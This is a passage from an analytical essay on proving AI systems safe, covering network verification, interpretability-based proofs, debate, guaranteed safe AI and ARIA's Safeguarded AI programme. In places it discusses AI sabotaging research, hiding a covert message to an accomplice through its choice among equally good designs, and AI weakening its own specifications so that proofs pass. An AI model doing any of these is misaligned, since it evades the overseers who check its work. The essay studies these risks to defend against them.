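equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and a single ReLU neuron can compute it. A network that adds up one such expression per condition outputs the total number of conditions exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. (A few more neurons make sure that the inputs are really 0 or 1.) Anyone who could always tell quickly whether a network can reach a given output could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and with them every problem in the class NP. Finding a bad input is NP-complete, and a safety proof has to show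 that there is none.

This result concerns the worst case, and practical networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves verified useful properties of networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. One property was that the score for a certain piece of advice stays within a limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

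Verification programs have improved a great deal since then. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual contest between them, have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The property to be proved for VGG-16, as in many of the contest's tasks, is local robustness, which means that changing a particular image by less than a set amount never changes the network's answer. A proof of this doesn't establish that the answer was right, or how the network classifies images that aren't close to the images tested.

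Leike considers GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Writing down the theorem would take at least 175 gigabytes, and the proof would have to cover around 10^10,000 possible inputs, most of them random noise that no user would type. There is also no precise property to prove. If the specification is "acts as people would want", it probably has to be learned too, perhaps by a second network with its own faults.

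Verifiers save time by tracking only the range of values each neuron can take, which loosens the bounds they can prove. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x) for the same input x between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range, 0 to 1, can prove only that the answer lies between −1 and 1. Better methods also track some of the relationships between neurons, but the bounds still tend to loosen with each layer, and in a deep network the final bound can be too wide to be useful.

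### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Leike suggests interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network do, as a way around this problem. Someone who understood every neuron could use that knowledge to write a much more compact proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models.

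The task was to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The prover then only needs to check how badly the other numbers could interfere.

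Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tried them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but the loss was smaller when the proof reflected the network's actual mechanism more faithfully. The main obstacle was noise in the trained weights, which deviate in many small ways from the simple algorithm they approximate, with no pattern that could be used to shorten a proof. These deviations mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof must cover the case where they all add up.

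Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the method in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2025). Their main example was a network that combines two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof took a third of the time needed to check every pair of rearrangements, and it guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Other explanations of how such networks work, published earlier, gave no useful bound on accuracy. So trying to prove a bound from an explanation is also a strict test of whether the explanation is right.

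This is progress against the second premise, but only on tasks where exhaustive checking was already possible and the correct answer was undisputed. A threefold reduction is also tiny compared with 10^10,000 inputs, and nobody has shown that the reduction grows fast enough with the size of the network.

### Would provable designs fall behind?

Russell advises changing the design when a proof fails. By that advice, if nobody can prove anything useful about a giant trained network, developers should build something else. Shah's exchange with Wiblin suggests why they may be reluctant. A company has to produce one set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and changing it to meet one of them, such as safety, has unforeseen effects on the others. Requiring the network to be open to proof as well would add a severe constraint.

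Requiring proofs can also restrict what a finished system does. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers an AI system that must attach a proof of safety to each action. The proofs are quick to check, but the system cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long, while a competitor without that rule can.

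Russell thinks the market will help. According to Shah's review, Russell argues in his book that standard-model machines are bad at learning what people prefer, and that there is huge economic pressure to do better. Shah would pay a lot for an assistant that learned his preferences about meeting times and scheduled everything by itself.

This is a good argument that companies will build machines that learn preferences, but a poor argument that those machines will have provable properties. Customers can see that the meetings are at the right times, but they get no visible benefit from a proof. Chatbots trained on human ratings already sell well without one. The licensing rules that Russell wants would change the incentive more directly, because developers who could not meet the standard could not sell their systems. The third premise is therefore mostly a forecast about regulation, and it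 could be false even if the other two are true.

### Estimates where proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, tries to keep the precision of a proof while giving up its certainty. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate of a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection.

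Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three particular neurons fire together, and each fires on 1 percent of inputs. From these facts alone, one can prove only that the catastrophe happens on between 0 and 1 percent of inputs. If the neurons are presumed independent, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If someone then notices that two of them read the same signal and always fire together, the estimate rises to one in 10,000. Each further argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas no further argument can invalidate a correct proof.

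A proof must allow for thousands of small errors all pointing the same way, but a heuristic argument can assume that they do not. This assumption deals with the noise that troubled Gross and colleagues, but it may be false. If the three neurons all respond to one rare trigger that nobody has found, the estimate of one in a million is wrong by a factor of up to 10,000, and nothing would indicate the error.

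Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce an output too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling. Methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity, which most resemble heuristic arguments, did better than ordinary sampling. A method that searches for inputs likely to produce the output did better still, at least at this scale.

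### Theorems about training by debate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has backed a different compromise, in which researchers try to prove things about the training game rather than the network's weights. In one such game, debate, two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who could not answer it unaided. Researchers want to show that honesty is the winning strategy, so that training the systems to win also trains them to be honest.

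An early difficulty was the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into a hundred steps and neither side can find the one wrong step in a reasonable time. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving (the institute's chief scientist) and Piliouras (2025) change the rules to deal with this. One system, the prover, splits the claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each. The prover then picks a step and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

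The estimator no longer needs to find the flaw. It can give each of the hundred steps a 99 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is then only 37 percent. An honest debater can provably win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the verdict. The hundred-step argument isn't stable, because at 99.9 percent per step the chance that they all hold rises to 90 percent. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument for its true claims, and whether one usually exists is an empirical question.

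*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, sets out what else would have to be true. Its example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at the debate game, that being good at it implies being mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The theorems bear on the second condition. The first could fail because of the same gap between ideal agent and trained network, since a system could hold back during training and never explore the strategies the theorems are about. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues want guarantees about exploration, which do not yet exist for large models.

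This is a more modest use of proof than Russell's template, but it shows which experiments are needed and applies to systems that companies know how to build.

### Limits on verifying every system

If some results from mathematical logic ruled out proofs of safety altogether, all of this would be wasted effort. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, in the following senses:

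- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if, whenever a human can provably solve some instance of a task, the system has a non-zero chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Turing. In the simplest case, take a system A that checks whether programs always halt, and write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs that the program halts, the program runs forever. Otherwise it stops at once. A safe A can never output that the program halts, because that answer would be false. So the program halts, and anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A cannot give that answer. Upgrading A to handle this program doesn't help, since one can write a new program that runs the upgraded system on its own code. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove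 a version for systems that output probabilities, which need only be accurate to within 0.25.

The theorem is sound, but it limits what a trusted system can do, not whether a system can be proved safe. It assumes that people already trust the system, and that trust can come from a proof. The only failures it guarantees are on puzzles built around the system's own answers. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, although they think self-referential cases may become less far-fetched as systems grow more general. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system could meet the definition and still do a great deal of harm.

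Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as a set of functions that count as safe behaviour, and a universal verifier as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether the function it computes is in that set. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no such verifier can exist for any property that some programs have and others lack.

The words "any program whatever" matter because programmers routinely prove particular sorting routines correct, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly. They write a routine whose structure makes the proof possible, and much of the insight behind the design also goes into the proof. Russell's proposal similarly needs one good design with a proof, so a verifier can be allowed to reject every design it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe.

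Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. If a rule for self-modification meets some technical conditions and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will preserve its safety status. He concludes that a system can be certified to stay safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

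That conclusion does not follow, as a small example shows. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers and never gives a negative number, and the modification rule adds 2 to every even answer and replaces every odd answer with −1. The rule makes a program that always answers 1 unsafe, so the theorem applies. But a program that always answers 0 will be changed to answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it stays safe forever. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that his theorem may no longer apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications, though the system would then lose some capacity for self-improvement.

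He also argues that one AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising another, as in debate. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches has blind spots, and one that is strong enough is just as hard to verify. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects certainty from debate, but the safety case built on debate requires only a system that is mostly honest, in a setting that can tolerate mistakes.

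The main difficulty in proving a trained network safe is the amount of computation required, rather than undecidability. A network with fixed weights and a maximum input length is a finite object, and Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can settle whether any particular finite structure is safe. But GPT-3 has 10^10,000 possible inputs, too many for anyone ever to search. How much computation a proof needs depends on how the network is built and how well people understand it.

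## Proving limits on what an AI can do in the world

A network that is far too big to verify can still produce outputs that are easy to verify. If a language model writes a 200-line program, anyone can apply formal verification to the program without analyzing the model's weights. Several proposals since 2023 build on this. They call for proofs about the network's outputs, or about the machines that would have to carry out its plans, rather than about the network itself.

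### Running only what carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest proposal of this kind in *Provably safe systems*. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Russell adopted Steve Omohundro's argument about machines resisting shutdown. Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python.

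People can leave the search for a proof to an AI system they do not trust, because even a superintelligent system cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem. In this plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this idea to physical machines. A graphics chip would run only code that carries a proof, and DNA synthesisers and drones would also need a proof to operate. Secure hardware would check the proofs and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Someone who wanted to release an engineered virus would then have to get past a check at every stage, from designing the virus to spreading it.

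Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the code running on such hardware will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They argue that networks succeed because they are easy to train, an advantage that no longer matters once training is over. An AI system could then rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code, or researchers could extract it with interpretability tools. They concede that converting everything a network has learned into code may take human-level intelligence, in which case the method could arrive too late. So far, researchers have explained only tiny networks well enough to prove things about them.

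The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument is that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This holds for a fixed mathematical description of a computer. But a proof may exist and be as long as an exhaustive search, so the lack of a known proof does not show that there is a flaw. Even when a proof holds for the description, the physical machine can leak secrets through its power supply, as in side-channel attacks on cryptography.

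### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put this plan into a broader family. The 17 authors include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.
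- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Ideally it reflects limits on risk that society has set by deliberation.
- The *verifier* supplies a proof or a bound showing that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

In symbols, if M is the world model and S the specification, a typical guarantee is

P(the system violates S | M is correct) ≤ ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would give if it worked. For world models, level 0 is having none, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is one proved to follow from the laws of physics. For specifications, level 3 is a set of hand-written rules about a few narrow properties, and level 7 encodes everything people might want in any context. For verifiers, the lowest levels are no guarantee and ad hoc testing, level 9 is a sound upper bound on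 the probability of failure, and level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read.

Russell's template theorem, which guarantees behaviour close to the best possible, would need something like the level 7 specification. Most guaranteed safe proposals try only to rule out particular harms. The paper lists the assistance game as one source of specifications. A verifier could check that a machine is provably beneficial to the human in the game, but the proof would depend on the game's assumptions about how people choose.

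One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose specification is a rulebook that ranks rules by priority. The world model covers the rest of the car, the road, the weather, and the people nearby. Neural networks still recognise objects, but nobody has to define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, because the specification concerns what the whole car does. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to follow and makes weaker assumptions about the road.

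Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest listing a set of things each person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This is safe but can make the system less useful. For example, a car that must avoid a collision whatever any pedestrian does will have to drive very slowly past every pedestrian.

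### What a wrong model costs

The guarantee holds only if the model of the world is accurate. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most p at each step. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 percent over a thousand steps. But it falls to 37 percent over a million steps, which a system that acts once a second takes in under twelve days.

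Invented figures show the same thing for a single decision. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and that experts are 99 percent confident in the model. If the model is wrong, nothing is known about the harm, so the total chance is at most

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.010001,

or about 1 percent. A proof a thousand times stronger would leave this figure almost unchanged. The real risk may be much lower, since a wrong model need not lead to harm, but the proof cannot establish that. To reach Russell's target of one in 100 million per year in this way, experts would have to be at least 99.999999 percent sure of the model.

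Some of the people most worried about superintelligence do not ask for proofs that an AI is safe. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers no, on the grounds that such a proof might not apply to what the AI actually does, "because we might be wrong about how the real world works".

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a verifier can work with many possible models and weaken its guarantee where their predictions differ. They add that every other safety method also relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible.

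The second reply is good, but it supports the method more as a way of organising assumptions than as a guarantee. The third is weaker. An attacker only needs to predict what will happen under the plan it has chosen, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the attacker could choose. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

### Objections from biology and engineering

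Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, supports formal verification as one method among several. He turned down an invitation to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that proofs based on a world model still require someone to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

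His main example is a DNA synthesiser that makes only what is provably safe for humans. He thinks building one would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Current simulations are very far from what this would require. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has trillions of much more complicated ones.

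Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less than Tegmark and Omohundro did. They propose synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences but not a simulation of the body. That seems achievable, but it would not stop a pathogen missing from the list.

Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough without data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics. They would estimate such facts from observations and allow generously for error. Omohundro answers more generally, in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), that a proof only has to put bounds on what a system can do, not simulate it. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring of stiffness k has a constant total energy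 E, so it can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long one waits and wherever it started. Engineers routinely use arguments like this. It is much less clear whether a human body or a society obeys any law simple enough to give useful bounds of this kind.

Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds challenges readers to write one for a biology laboratory that blocks dangerous outcomes without also blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent pandemics. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, adds in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler. Omohundro replies that AI-driven attacks are coming anyway, and that defences without precise rules will be easier to exploit. He would start with narrow rules, such as requiring valid credentials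 to log in, and leave the larger philosophical questions for later. This approach is sensible, but it gives up on specifying harm in general.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-checkable software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best. Another commenter guessed that the whole plan would need at least a five-to-ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI to help. Omohundro expects AI to do most of the work, and thinks an AI that cannot prove its actions safe "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". That is a coherent rule for regulators, but it gives a company no reason to accept it while its competitors do not.

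Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked, a proposal specific enough for the two sides to bet on. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design and built at least three of the locks. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The co-author, who breaks even at these stakes with a one-in-eleven chance of winning, later put the chance below 10 percent because no relevant project had started in the previous six months. A lock is far simpler than a DNA synthesiser, so the lack of progress is a discouraging sign for proofs about physical machines, though it may reflect too little effort more than an inability to build the lock.

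### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tested the idea in practice through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original 2024 plan was to have AI run systems such as power grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. Success would help persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that lets through only actions that meet the specification.

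In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and would soon have most of the necessary skills. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It made this decision because AI was getting better at formal work faster than the programme had assumed, so the decision is not evidence against proofs.

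ARIA's later decision to cancel a planned call for projects on physical systems counts more heavily against the original plan. The projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than open-ended chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper cannot protect anyone from a model that people can run without it. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

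An earlier American military programme offers a good precedent. Its formally verified software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even aboard a helicopter with people in it. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can make such proofs practical for widely used software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

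The gatekeeper was meant to guarantee the effects of an AI's actions, whereas a verified firewall guarantees only that certain attacks on it fail, whoever makes them. This is much easier to prove because it requires describing only the firewall and what an attacker can send to it. Proving that a program will never help to break into anything would require describing everything the program might ever reach.

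Even then, as Ammann notes, outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof describes the system in front of them. The thesis also leaves open whether advanced models will stay steerable enough through 2030 to give people reliable help.

### Why Dalrymple changed his mind

In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann (ARIA, 2026) and became its technical adviser. He discusses his change of view in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

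Dalrymple still believes the method is technically feasible. It treats unsafe AI "kind of like uranium", sealed in a container while people extract useful work from it. The container alone isn't enough, because an AI with a choice of answers could use the choice to do harm. If 1,024 designs for a face mask were equally good, the AI could pass a ten-bit message to an accomplice by picking one of them. Dalrymple would therefore add perhaps fifty ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until the AI can prove that only one answer is best. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse. He estimates that tasks people could specify this precisely produce 5 to 12 percent of GDP.

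Dalrymple has given up hope that everyone will work this way. In 2022 he expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thinks it would already have had to be ready. The plan also assumed that every developer with enough computing power would agree to use AI safely. He thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking machines has ended the prospect of a general slowdown, but that agreements against misuse are still possible.

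He has also become more optimistic about the models. Most new ones since 2025 have seemed wiser to him, and his estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from over 70 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent. He now expects many well-behaved AI systems to work together against rogue ones, and sees formal proofs as a way for the cooperating systems to trust one another.

His points about time and politics apply to any plan that needs all developers to adopt a provable design, including Russell's. His optimism about the models is harder to assess because it rests mainly on his own conversations with them, and he says he cannot transfer this evidence to anyone else. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessors, which is evidence against his optimism.

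### AI systems that write proofs

In 2024 Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. The advocates of proof were right about this. The gain could be large for software because, as Ammann points out, the effort of verifying a system has historically scaled poorly with its size. ARIA's cybersecurity projects are meant to find out how far AI can change that.

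Proofs of this kind establish properties of the software, not of the AI that wrote them. People can accept them without trusting the AI, as Tegmark and Omohundro described. The properties can also be narrow. For example, an AI might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof would not cover larger inputs or show that the program computes the right answers.

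Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds as long as the AI cannot choose what to prove. An AI that writes its own specification could leave out any requirement that is hard to meet, as with the sorting routine that returns an empty list. According to Ammann's thesis, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit both carefully. ARIA therefore funds tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can check what many more AI agents have set out to prove.
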